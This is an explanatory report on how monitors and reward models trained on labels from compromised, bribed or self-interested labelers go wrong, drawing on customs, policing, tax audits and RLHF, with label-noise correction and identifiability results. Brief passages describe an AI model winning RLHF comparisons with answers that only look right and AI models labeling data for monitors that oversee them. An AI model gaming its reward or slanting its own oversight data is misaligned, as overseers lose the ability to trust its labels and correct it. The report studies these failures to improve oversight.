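# Training monitors and reward models on labels from the actors they oversee

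## How a monitor comes to learn from the actors it watches

A monitor is a model that flags misconduct or chooses which cases someone should inspect. Customs offices use monitors to pick containers, insurers use them to pick claims, and AI developers use them to watch other AI models. Most monitors learn from past cases, each with a recorded judgment such as "fraud" or "no fraud". The recorded judgment is the label, and whoever produces it is the labeler. The ground truth is what actually happened. Training finds patterns that predict the label, so the model follows the label even where it differs from the ground truth, and the training procedure doesn't flag the difference.

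Label errors that depend on the overseen actor pose a different problem from random errors, which are an ordinary matter of data quality. The overseen actor is the person, firm, official or AI model whose conduct the monitor checks. For example, a customs inspector who takes a broker's bribes also writes the records that the office's fraud model learns from. That inspector is a compromised labeler, and each false "no fraud" entry is a contaminated label.

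A reward model is closely related to a monitor. It learns from judgments of outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a language model that merely continues text into a usable assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the process in four steps. First, annotators compare or rank alternative outputs. Second, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same output. Third, a reward model learns from the results to score any output, including ones nobody has compared. Fourth, the main model trains on those scores until high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers can then repeat the process, collecting new feedback with the updated model and refining the reward model (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

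Ground truth is fairly plain in customs, where an honest person could open the container, but less so for preferences. Coyne points out that an annotator's judgment may stand in for the designers' view, serve as evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public, and that developers seldom decide which they mean. Until they do, it is hard to say what would make a given label wrong. But an annotator who takes money to prefer one company's answers has contaminated the labels under all three interpretations.

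The problem arises in four settings. In fraud detection, tax audits and customs inspection, officials or analysts decide what counts as a violation, and the people they examine may be able to bribe them. When companies buy labels from paid annotators, the annotators may copy from one another or agree on their answers. In RLHF, an annotator with a stake in the model's behaviour can slant the comparisons, and the model in training can win comparisons with answers that only look right. AI models now also label data, including data for monitors that will oversee them or their successors.

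### From the act to the training set

Suppose an importer understates the value of a container of shoes. For the training data to label the declaration "fraud", someone has to select it for inspection, examine the goods, judge that the importer committed fraud, and record that judgment. If any of these steps fails, the declaration is either labeled "no fraud" or missing from the data.

Most customs declarations are never selected for inspection, so they get no label from it. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that most customs offices inspect roughly 1–5% of goods. Labels that exist only for the cases someone chose to examine are called selective labels, and the person choosing can decide not to examine a particular case. *Inspecting less to inspect better*, on customs in developing countries, calls the dependence on human judgment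 in this selection a major shortcoming for this reason. Automated decisions can also leave labels missing. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that when a shop's system blocks a suspicious user, the block also hides the later escalation that would have supplied a label.

Examining a shipment is different from judging whether it is fraudulent. In a randomized trial by Chalendard and Duhaut, customs inspectors who were monitored more closely scanned more shipments but detected no more fraud and collected no more revenue. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that certain brokers in Madagascar's main port were paired with certain inspectors far more often than chance would predict, and that those inspectors were less likely to call the brokers' riskier declarations fraudulent.

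*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes how New York precinct commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime down. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet quotas, so the records left out real crimes and included false ones. Of the thirteen American jurisdictions the paper examined, nine had data from periods of unlawful or biased policing available to train or inform systems that predict crime. Chicago was the clear case of direct use, but in most of the nine the researchers could not establish how far the data had affected predictions.

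In the last step, the training procedure uses the labels without checking them. Kim and colleagues label the officer an "oracle" in their diagram of the customs process and treat the officer's finding as ground truth. This was reasonable for their experiments, because the three African countries that supplied the data had been inspecting nearly everything by hand, but it is a strong assumption elsewhere. Laporte, in *Risk management systems*, shows how to calculate a simpler risk score from a year of Senegalese records, in which 1,105 of 104,697 declarations are marked 1 for "infraction" and the rest 0. Each importer's risk is the share of that importer's past declarations marked 1, so an importer whom the inspectors protect gets a low score just as an honest importer does. Mikuriya and Cantens observe in *If algorithms dream of Customs, do customs officials dream of algorithms?* that such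 a model learns from detected fraud, and that corruption can keep some fraudsters out of the training data altogether.

### Self-labeling, collusion and deception

Sometimes the labeler and the overseen actor are the same. When police commanders are held responsible for crime figures and also control what goes into them, their department is labeling its own performance. An AI model that grades transcripts of its own behaviour does the same. Having a stake in the result can bias the labels even without bribery or conspiracy.

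In the customs case, the labeler is a separate party who colludes with the overseen actor or takes its money. The inspector knows the container holds undeclared goods and writes "no fraud" anyway. These errors are concentrated in the cases of whoever is paying, which makes them so damaging to a model that looks for patterns by broker or importer.

An honest labeler can also be deceived. A forged invoice can convince an inspector, and a fluent answer with a hidden mistake can convince an annotator. Mikuriya and Cantens mention wrong values that customs regularly accepts, which a model will then treat as normal.

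All of these can leave the same false "no fraud" entry in the file, but they need different remedies. Better scanners and more time help an inspector whom importers are fooling. A bribed inspector given the same scanner would probably scan more but record no more fraud, much as happened in Chalendard and Duhaut's trial, where they too suspected corruption. A bonus for accuracy might persuade the bribed inspector to report honestly, but it would not help one who cannot tell a good forgery from a real invoice.

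### Ten thousand import declarations

We can calculate the damage for a hypothetical customs office that receives 10,000 declarations in a year, 1,000 of them from a few favoured brokers who bribe the inspectors. Inspectors examine every declaration and never accuse an honest importer. They record 80% of the fraud by ordinary brokers and miss the rest through haste or error, but they record only 10% of the fraud by favoured brokers. These percentages are reporting rates, meaning the share of a group's true violations that inspectors record.

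| | Favoured brokers | Other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| True frauds | 300 (30%) | 900 (10%) |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 80% |
| Recorded frauds | 30 | 720 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 3% | 8% |

With no false accusations, the recorded rate is the true rate times the reporting rate, which is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 for the favoured brokers and 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for the others. A model that takes the filing broker as an input and fits the records well will predict 3% and 8%, so it will rank the favoured brokers as the safest group in the port when they are actually the riskiest.

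The reversal would also occur with less thorough corruption. Favoured brokers commit fraud three times as often as the rest, so their recorded fraud rate is lower whenever inspectors report their fraud at less than a third of the rate for other brokers, which here means below about 27%. A larger sample from the same office would not help, because a hundred thousand declarations would again give 3% and 8%, only with more confidence.

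Testing the model on records held back from training won't catch the mistake, because those records come from the same inspectors. Laporte judged his scores by comparing them with recorded infractions. With one of them, inspecting the highest-scoring 20.6% of declarations would have caught 96.6% of the infractions on file. That figure counts only the infractions that inspectors recorded. In the made-up port, a rule that exempted favoured brokers from inspection entirely would still cover 720 of the 750 recorded frauds, or 96%, but only 75% of the actual frauds.

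### When the model picks the next inspections

In the second year, trade is the same, but the office can afford only 2,000 inspections and uses the model to choose the declarations with the highest predicted risk. All of them come from ordinary brokers. If the model cannot tell ordinary brokers apart, inspectors open about 200 fraudulent shipments and record fraud in 160 of them. An office that knew the true rates would have inspected all 1,000 favoured declarations and 1,000 others, and would have opened about 400 fraudulent shipments.

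The second year's data are worse than the first year's. If the office codes every declaration without a recorded infraction as 0, as Laporte did, the favoured brokers' recorded rate falls from 3% to 0%, compared with 1.8% for the others (160 out of 9,000). If it leaves out unexamined declarations, the new data include no declarations from the favoured brokers and can't be used to check the old estimate of 3%.

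Even if the director had dismissed every corrupt inspector on the first day of that second year, the favoured brokers' record would look the same, because the honest replacements would never open their containers. The bias began in the inspectors' judgments, but it now affects which containers the office chooses to inspect, so it can outlast the inspectors who caused it. Importers with something to hide also have good reason to switch to a favoured broker, so the true rate may climb while the recorded rate stays at zero.

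Allocating inspections in proportion to past discoveries eventually leads to the same result as sending them all to the top of the list. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled this rule with a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. An urn holds balls of two colours, one per area. The officer draws a ball, returns it, visits the matching area and, after discovering a crime there, adds another ball of that colour. The researchers proved that whenever the two discovery rates differ, even if they are as close as 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%. With the customs office's rates of 3% and 8%, the share of inspections going to favoured brokers would tend to zero.

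Ensign and colleagues also found a repair. If 90% of visits go to one area and 10% to the other, the repair discards 90% of the crimes discovered in the first area and 10% of those discovered in the second before updating the urn. This cancels the extra discoveries that come only from extra visits, so the shares of visits settle in proportion to the discovery rates. Ensign and colleagues assume that an officer on the spot discovers crime at its true rate, and they warn that the repair may fail otherwise. It would fail in the customs office, because it corrects for the choice of whom to inspect but not for errors in the inspectors' judgments. The repaired urn would send 3/(3 + 8), or 27%, of inspections to the favoured brokers, where the true rates call for 30/(30 + 10), or 75%.

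The choice of which cases to label can mislead a monitor even when the labels are correct. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim its model rates most suspicious and always learns the truth about that claim. Over 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, the insurer kept picking the same kind of claim, and its estimates settled on wrong values. When it drew claims at random, with a higher chance for more suspicious ones, its estimates settled on the correct values.

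Kim and colleagues replayed real import records with a 10% inspection rate. In one country, inspecting only the most suspicious goods brought in 15.6% of the extra duty that a perfect choice would have raised, and giving a tenth of the inspections to random picks raised this to 56.7%. They attribute the low figure to shifts in trade patterns that the model had no chance to learn. In the other two countries, the random picks made almost no difference (59.6% against 61.5%, and 83.2% against 84.0%), so the size of the risk from this loop depends on the country.

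Random selection would also help the hypothetical port, up to a point. If 200 of its 2,000 inspections were chosen at random, about 20 would fall on favoured brokers, and about 6 of those would involve fraud. Honest inspectors, catching the usual 80%, would record about five of the six, while the bribed inspectors would record fewer than one on average.

RLHF can create a similar loop when developers repeat it over several rounds. If the first annotators preferred confident answers to correct ones, the updated model produces more confident answers, and the next annotators compare those. They are then less likely to see a plainer, correct answer that might have exposed the mistake.

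## Which wrong labels can be corrected, and which cannot

In the hypothetical port, only 450 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, but the model ranks the brokers backwards. Other models learn well from data in which 40% of the labels are wrong. The number of errors matters less than what they depend on, and contamination falls into four kinds on that basis.

Random error is a slip unrelated to the particular case, such as ticking the wrong box. Its rate may differ between frauds and honest declarations, because overlooking a fraud is easier than inventing one, but within each group it is the same for every broker and cargo.

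Case-dependent error is more likely on some cases than on others. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of a blurred image, which people mislabel more often than a sharp one. Similarly, a customs inspector is more likely to mislabel a good forgery than a crude one. In both examples, the labeler is honest and would get the answer right with a better view.

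Self-interested misreporting happens when a labeler knows the answer, or deliberately avoids learning it, and gains by recording something else. Coordinated misreporting happens when several labelers, or a labeler and an overseen actor, agree on which labels to record, so the same false answer can come from several people who appear to be independent.

Motive is mostly absent from the statistical literature. A forged invoice that fools a labeler and a bribe that persuades one to lie both produce errors whose rate varies with the case, and the same mathematics covers both. Coordination adds a further problem because it leads different labelers to make the same errors.

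### When every case has the same error rates

Let p be the true probability that a certain type of declaration is fraudulent. Let a be the share of honest declarations that inspectors record as fraud, and b the share of frauds that they record as honest. A recorded fraud can arise in two ways. Either the declaration is fraudulent and the inspector records it, which has probability (1 − b)p, or it is honest and the inspector accuses the importer wrongly, which has probability a(1 − p). The recorded probability r is the sum:

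r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + a

With a = 2% and b = 20%, a true risk of 10% appears in the records as 9.8%, and a true risk of 30% as 25.4%. The gap narrows but the order stays the same. The order is preserved whenever a + b is below 1, because r then rises with p, so a model that learns r will rank the cases correctly. If a + b is exactly 1, then r equals a for every case and the labels carry no information, as Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan point out in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016). If a + b is above 1, the ranking is reversed. For example, if inspectors accused 60% of honest importers and cleared 60% of the frauds, an office that knew this could still get useful information by reversing their answers.

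The wrong labels don't change how declarations rank by probability of fraud, but they do change where the cut-off should be. At the rates above, a recorded probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of about 62%, so a model that flags only declarations with a recorded probability above 50% will miss some that are more likely fraudulent than not.

The standard remedy comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Training works by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that disagree with the labels. Write L(yes) for the penalty that a prediction would incur if the label were "fraud", and L(no) for the penalty if the label were "no fraud". Natarajan and colleagues replace the penalty for a recorded "fraud" with

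[(1 − a) L(yes) − b L(no)] / (1 − a − b)

and the penalty for a recorded "no fraud" with

[(1 − b) L(no) − a L(yes)] / (1 − a − b).

On average, the corrected penalties equal those that the true labels would have given. For the ordinary brokers, a = 0 and b = 20%, so the penalty is 1.25 L(yes) − 0.25 L(no) for a recorded fraud and still L(no) for a recorded "no fraud". Out of ten true frauds, inspectors record eight and miss two. The average penalty for a true fraud is therefore 0.8 × [1.25 L(yes) − 0.25 L(no)] + 0.2 × L(no), which equals L(yes), and nobody needs to know which frauds were missed.

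On artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods of Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy. But the correction involves dividing by 1 − a − b, which magnifies chance variation. When a + b is 0.9, the magnification is tenfold, so the office needs far more data.

It also requires the values of a and b. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) observes that most methods of this type either take the error rates as given or estimate them from clean labels, repeated labels or extra assumptions. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applies the approach to deep networks, first estimating the error rates and then correcting the loss. A common assumption is that the data contain anchor points, which are cases whose true answer is certain. If every container from one warehouse held contraband and inspectors recorded it in 80% of them, b would be 20% for that warehouse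 and, if error rates are constant, 20% everywhere else too.

### When the rates depend on the case

The port's inspectors miss 90% of the favoured brokers' frauds but only 20% of everyone else's, so no single b applies to the whole port. Because a + b is below 1 in both groups, the ranking stays correct within each group, but it reverses between them.

Correcting the labels with an average miss rate doesn't help. Inspectors miss 450 of the port's 1,200 frauds, so the overall miss rate b is 37.5%. Using that figure for everyone raises the favoured brokers' estimated fraud rate from 3% to 4.8% and the others' from 8% to 12.8%. Both estimates are still wrong, and they still rank the two groups in the wrong order. Any other single pair of rates (with a + b below 1) would also preserve that order, because the correction multiplies both estimates by the same positive number and shifts them by the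 same amount.

Error rates that vary between cases are not always this harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that if a equals b in each case and both are below one half, the recorded probability falls on the same side of 50% as the true one, however much the rates vary between cases. That is enough for sorting pictures into cats and dogs. But a customs office has to rank declarations, nearly all of which are probably honest, and varying error rates can still change their order. A declaration with a true risk of 10% and error rates of 30% appears to have a risk of 34%, while one with a true risk of 20% and error rates of 5% appears to have a risk of 23%.

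Menon and colleagues also show that errors caused by honest difficulty can leave the ranking of cases by true probability intact. This requires that errors are most common where the true probability is near 50% and become rarer as cases become clearer, and that the miss rate minus the false-accusation rate does not grow as the true probability grows. In one experiment, they flipped about 40% of the labels on handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly on the digits that were hardest to tell apart. An algorithm that was not given the error rates, and assumed only that the chance of a "yes" rises with some weighted score, got 88% of the test digits right, compared with 83% for a standard regression.

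Bribery in the port violates the condition on the miss rate. As the true risk rises from 10% to 30%, the miss rate rises from 20% to 90%, and no false accusations offset the increase. Bribes probably often have this effect, since importers with more to hide have more reason to pay.

### Two ports with the same records

If the office knew both reporting rates, it could divide 3% by 10% and 8% by 80% and recover the truth. The argument that it cannot work out these rates from the labels alone has three premises:

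1. Inspectors never accuse an honest importer, so the recorded rate is the true rate times the reporting rate.
2. The office sees the declarations and the inspectors' labels, and has no other evidence of which declarations were fraudulent.
3. The office has no grounds for ruling out either of two explanations for the favoured brokers' 3%: a true rate of 30% with 10% reporting, or a true rate of 3.75% with 80% reporting.

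Imagine that each explanation is true of a different port.

| | Port A | Port B |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured brokers' true fraud rate | 30% | 3.75% |
| Reporting rate for their frauds | 10% | 80% |
| Recorded fraud rate | 3% | 3% |
| Other brokers' true fraud rate | 10% | 10% |
| Right policy | Inspect favoured brokers first | Inspect favoured brokers last |

If the recorded rates match for every type of declaration, any file of labels is as likely in Port A as in Port B. A method that uses only the file will therefore give each answer equally often in both ports, even though the correct answers differ. The true rate is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it.

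More detailed records do not help either. For each combination of broker, cargo and route, any reporting rate between the recorded rate and 100% is consistent with the records, and dividing the recorded rate by it gives the matching true rate. The true rate must be at least the recorded rate, because inspectors cannot report more fraud than there is, so the favoured brokers' true rate is somewhere between 3% and 100%.

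If inspectors may also make false accusations, the labels no longer give even a lower bound on the true rate. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of labels are "yes". The true answer could always be "yes", with labelers missing 30% of cases. It could equally be "yes" 70% of the time, with labelers missing 10% of those cases and wrongly saying "yes" in 23.3% of the rest.

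Im and Grigas turned this type of argument into a theorem. They consider three types of case, one of which is always a violation and another never, so that anchor points exist. The third type has two possible worlds. For example, in one world 62.5% of these cases are violations and labelers miss a fifth of them, while in the other 37.5% are violations and labelers wrongly flag a fifth of the non-violations. In both worlds, labelers record 50% of these cases as violations. Im and Grigas prove that for any method and any sample size, there is a situation in which the method's error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16, where ρ is an upper limit on a + b. When ρ is 40%, this gap is at least 2.5 percentage points.

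They also show that ordinary training on the noisy labels has excess error at most proportional to ρ, so without further information, a more sophisticated method can improve the guarantee only by a constant factor. *Label Noise* (2024) proves a similar limit for problems with more than two categories.

### Inferring what the labeler wants

The office would face a similar obstacle if it instead studied the inspectors' conduct to infer whether they are trying to report fraud, and so how far to trust their labels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found this obstacle in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included). An observer sees only the actions. A chess player who loses every game might be trying to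 win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. Watching for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea on explanations of a person's behaviour, measuring each explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. One useless explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, and a few more lines of code turn that behaviour into the useless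 explanation. So the program for the useless explanation is never much longer than the shortest program for any explanation that fits.

Another rival explanation reverses both parts of a sensible one, so that the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it. It predicts the same behaviour and is about as short. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the useless one, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

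Armstrong and Mindermann offer the point about length as a conjecture. All the results on simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The theorem that any goal fits any behaviour doesn't need this assumption. They add, using a result on corrupted rewards by Everitt and colleagues, that if a machine cannot determine the goals of the person it serves, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible goals will be at least half of the worst possible loss.

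In the port, preferring the simpler explanation would do harm. A single reporting rate of 80% for all brokers is simpler than one rate for most brokers and another for a favoured few, but it implies that the favoured brokers' true rate is 3.75%, which wrongly clears them.

### Whether realistic assumptions are enough

One objection is that nobody starts from total ignorance. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree, and a customs director knows a good deal about ports. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and write that their result is "no reason for despair". They say people can judge motives because they share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that a few such assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from the data.

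In the port, the director could send inspectors to the right containers with only a rough assumption about how much of the favoured brokers' fraud inspectors report. If the director is confident that inspectors report 80% of ordinary brokers' fraud, those brokers' true rate is 10%. The favoured brokers are riskier if inspectors report less than 30% of their fraud. A director who knows only that inspectors report between 5% and 20% of it can place the favoured brokers' true rate between 15% and 60%, which is above the ordinary brokers' 10%.

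Some methods also find wrong labels without any clean ones. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, look at how each training example would change a network's parameters. They ignore the size of the change and compare its pattern with the average pattern for each category. They flag an example if it fits better under another label. They tested this on a photo collection in which human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images, using models that had already learned to reproduce nearly all the mistakes. The method rated a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 94–96% of the time. Retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by an average of 11.6 percentage points across 22 sets of noisy image labels.

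This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because these methods assume that its third premise is false. Li and colleagues compute their averages from the recorded labels, so they rely on each category's average still resembling its true members. Other methods assume that very similar cases have the same true answer. Liu and colleagues report that this held for over 99% of images when a model learned to measure similarity from clean labels, but for only around 80% when it learned from noisy ones. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, note that another popular shortcut, trusting the examples that a model fits easily, tends to leave out informative cases near the boundary between categories.

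These assumptions are outside information, which answers the objection but doesn't make them bad assumptions. Records can refute some of them. Im and Grigas cite a statistical test that Chen and colleagues used to find that error rates are not constant in real datasets. But when two assumptions both fit the records, such as 10% reporting and 80% reporting, the records cannot show which is right.

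Self-interested labelers make this worse because, unlike honest annotators, they can adapt their errors to whatever the office assumes. For example, a bribed inspector who learns that the office treats very low fraud rates as suspicious can report a few of the favoured brokers' smallest frauds to make the records look normal.

### An overworked inspector and a bribed one

Suppose one inspector handles all the favoured brokers' declarations on a busy night shift. The inspector might be honest but have so little time that nobody could find more than one fraud in ten. Or the inspector might have plenty of time and find nearly every fraud, but take bribes to record only the crudest tenth. A hurried search would have found the same frauds, so the files would be identical in both cases.

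The difference hardly matters for training a monitor. The reporting rate is 10% in both versions, and the same correction applies. If a trusted team searched the containers again, it would find fraud in 30% of them either way, and the office could fix its model without learning whether the inspector was corrupt.

To decide what to do about the inspector, the office still has to change something and watch the result. If it halved the workload, an honest inspector's recorded rate would rise from 3% towards 24%, the rate that 80% reporting would give, while a bribed inspector's would stay at 3%. Alternatively, the office could put an honest colleague on the same shift with the same workload. The colleague would also record about 3% if time were the problem, and about 24% if bribery were. Either test could fail if the inspector knows about it, because a bribed inspector can report honestly until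 it is over. The inspector may also be overworked and bribed, in which case each test would reveal only part of the problem.

### What can tell the two ports apart

Trusted labels are the most direct kind of outside information. If a team that the brokers cannot influence searches 100 randomly chosen containers from the favoured brokers, it should find about 30 frauds in Port A and about 4 in Port B. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) develops this idea for datasets that are mostly unreliable. With such data, an algorithm may be unable to settle on one answer but still able to produce a short list of candidates, and a small verified sample can pick out the right one.

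According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), the verified sample can be much smaller than the number of quantities to estimate. But earlier algorithms produced lists of only rough answers, so the final estimate was also rough. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that an algorithm can still learn certain yes/no rules when most of the paid workers are adversarial, provided the rest make only ordinary errors.

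Assigning declarations to inspectors by lottery also helps, because every inspector then receives roughly the same mix of honest and fraudulent cargo. Suppose that honest inspectors record fraud in 24% of the favoured brokers' declarations and bribed inspectors in 3%. In a large sample, only a difference between the inspectors can explain that gap. The comparison also raises the lower bound on the true rate from 3% to 24%, although recovering the actual 30% requires knowing how much fraud the honest inspectors miss. This method fails if every inspector takes the same bribes, because their recorded rates will not differ.

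The office can estimate error rates without knowing the truth if it has independent labels for each declaration. With one label per declaration, it has only the recorded rate from which to work out three unknowns, p, a and b. If three inspectors with the same error rates judge each declaration separately, the office can count how often none, one, two or all three of them report fraud. Those four shares add up to 100%, so they supply three separate numbers, enough for three unknowns. Liu and colleagues prove that three such labels are necessary and sufficient. The shares also fit a second solution with "yes" and "no" swapped, but the assumption that a + b is below 1 rules it out. For questions with C possible answers, Nguyen and colleagues put the requirement at 2C − 1 labels per case, or 1,999 per picture for a collection with a thousand categories.

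The counting works only if the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is known. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the classic statistical model for combining annotators makes the same assumption. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) studies images with several tags each, and proves that three noisy tags are no longer enough to find one tag's error rates when the other two are still related once that tag's true value is known. In the port, three inspectors who all write what the broker tells them provide no more information than one.

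Later consequences can expose a fraud regardless of what the inspector wrote. An importer who declared 1,000 pairs of shoes may report 5,000 sales to the tax office, and a program an annotator approved may crash when someone runs it. Such evidence often comes late and covers only some cases, so using it to estimate a reporting rate requires further assumptions. It is also of little use if the overseen actor can suppress it.

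Finally, a model may already have learned something that contradicts its new labels. Li and colleagues audited image models that had trained on a large general photo collection before training on any of the noisy labels. In the 19 sets of noisy labels with known true categories, the audit's suggested replacement for a wrong label was typically right 73% of the time.

A customs model trained on honest records from another port might recognise undervalued shoes whichever broker filed the papers. That would expose the favoured brokers if their frauds resemble other people's, but not if they pay to get some cargo through that the other port has never caught.

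## Missing and one-sided labels in fraud detection and tax audits

Suppose a tax office oversees 1,000 restaurants, 200 of which understate their takings. The office audits 100 restaurants, including 40 of those 200, and catches 30 of the 40. Its records then have 30 restaurants marked "evasion", 70 marked "nothing found" and 900 with no mark.

These labels are selective because 900 restaurants have none. Ten of the 70 "nothing found" labels are false. They are the only false ones, since a missing label records no finding.

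If the office codes "evasion" as 1 and everything else as 0, it turns the blanks into "no" labels. The labels are then one-sided, meaning that a "yes" is reliable but a case labeled "no" may still be a violation. In this example, 170 of the 970 zeros belong to evaders. Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, in *Refining public policies with machine learning*, mention a study of firms in Delhi with one-sided labels. Its data included 538 known frauds among about 300,000 firms, and used the same code for firms that had passed an audit and firms that nobody had audited.

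The restaurants' reporting rate is 15%, because 30 of the 200 evaders end up on record. That rate is the product of two others. The office audited 20% of the evaders, and the auditors caught 75% of those. More audits would raise the first rate and better auditors would raise the second, but the office can't tell from the labels which of the two is low.

Auditors may also choose restaurants using information that isn't in the data, such as which ones are full every night. In the example, 40% of the audited restaurants evade tax, compared with about 18% of the rest. If the two groups file similar returns, a model trained on the audits would predict 40% for both, even if every audit were correct. A customs inspector who avoids checking favoured brokers causes the opposite error, because the unexamined cases are then riskier than the examined ones.

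### Learning from confirmed violations alone

Positive-unlabeled learning methods handle one-sided labels by treating recorded violations as correct and everything else as unknown. Elkan and Noto describe a simple and influential version in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008).

Let p(x) be the true probability that a case with features x is a violation, and let g(x) be the probability that the file records a violation for such a case. Let c be the reporting rate. If nobody records a false "yes", and every violation has the same chance of entering the record, then

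g(x) = c × p(x), and therefore p(x) = g(x) / c.

An ordinary model trained to separate the ones from the zeros estimates g(x). To estimate c, the reporting rate, Elkan and Noto hold back some confirmed violations and average the model's predictions for them. This works when the features determine whether a case is a violation, because p(x) is then 1 for every confirmed violation and g(x) equals c. If the confirmed violations instead came from types of case that are violations only half the time, the predictions would average half of c, and the office would overestimate how many violations it misses.

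The same assumptions give the chance that a case marked 0 is a violation anyway:

(1 − c) p(x) / (1 − c p(x)).

For the 100 audited restaurants, p is 40% and c is 75%, which gives 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. That matches the ten evaders among the 70 restaurants marked "nothing found".

Statisticians call the assumption that every violation is equally likely to be recorded "selected completely at random". It allows violations to be more common in some types of case than in others. The assumption fails when a group is protected, because that group's violations are recorded less often than other groups'.

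For example, inspectors at the hypothetical port from earlier in the report record 80% of ordinary brokers' 900 frauds and 10% of favoured brokers' 300. Suppose, in the method's favour, that the cargo details reveal every fraud, so that a good model predicts 0.8 for each ordinary broker's fraud, 0.1 for each favoured broker's fraud and zero for honest declarations. The office averages these predictions over the 750 confirmed frauds. Since 720 of them come from ordinary brokers, the average is (720 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.1) / 750, or about 77%, compared with a true reporting rate of 62.5%.

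The office would therefore estimate about 970 frauds instead of 1,200. It would also give each of the favoured brokers' frauds a probability of 0.1 / 0.77, or 13%, even though the cargo details are enough to identify each one with certainty. Protected frauds are scarce in the sample the office uses to measure how much it misses, so the estimate misses more of them when the protection works better.

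Reporting rates also vary without bribery. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, collected 18 years of records on companies listed in China and found that only 30% of frauds came to light in the year they occurred. The most recent years in such a dataset will therefore show fewer frauds than occurred. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators prefer to declare a fraud only when confident, and that whether a fraud stays hidden depends on the company and the companies connected to it.

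### What audit labels reveal about the miss rate

*Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how far an office can estimate its own miss rate from one-sided labels. The researchers worked with the Greek tax authority on 550 firms in a regulated part of the energy market, all of which the authority had prioritised for inspection in 2023. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. The other 513 were labelled zero, which meant either that nobody had inspected the firm or that an inspection had found nothing.

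Their model follows Elkan and Noto in assuming that every violating firm has the same miss rate, 1 − c. It is Bayesian, so it starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrows the range as far as the data allow.

The labels alone set an upper limit on the miss rate. Suppose the authority has recorded violations at 72% of firms of the riskiest type. The true share can't exceed 100%, so inspectors catch at least 72% of violators and miss at most 28%. Setting a lower limit requires a looser version of an anchor point, the assumption that some type of firm is nearly certain to be in violation. If at least 90% of the riskiest type are violators, inspectors catch at most 72/90, or 80%, of them, and the miss rate is at least 20%. Without such an assumption, the miss rate could be zero. Bourazas and colleagues call the assumption plausible for audit data but impossible to verify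 from the labels, for the same reason that two ports with different fraud rates can have identical records.

In simulations, the estimates were poor even when the labels followed the model's rules. Each dataset had 400 firms, including 45 violators, and the researchers hid 15 of the violators at random. The true miss rate was therefore 33%, but the estimates averaged 19% over 100 datasets. Ranges that should have contained the true value 80% of the time did so 47% of the time.

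The researchers then hid the violators who looked least suspicious, which is closer to what a careful evader or a bribed inspector would do. The average estimate fell to 13%, so an office relying on it would have been most reassured when the hiding was most deliberate. The ranges contained the true value in only 2% of datasets. On average, the model estimated between four and five hidden violators when there were 15.

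The model was much better at ranking firms than at counting hidden violators. With random hiding, it rated a hidden violator above a compliant firm 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With deliberate hiding, it still did so 72% of the time, but a version that used only the firms' own characteristics fell to 58%. The full model also used a network of links between firms, and the hiding in the simulation did not depend on those links. A firm has less control over its trading partners than over the figures it reports.

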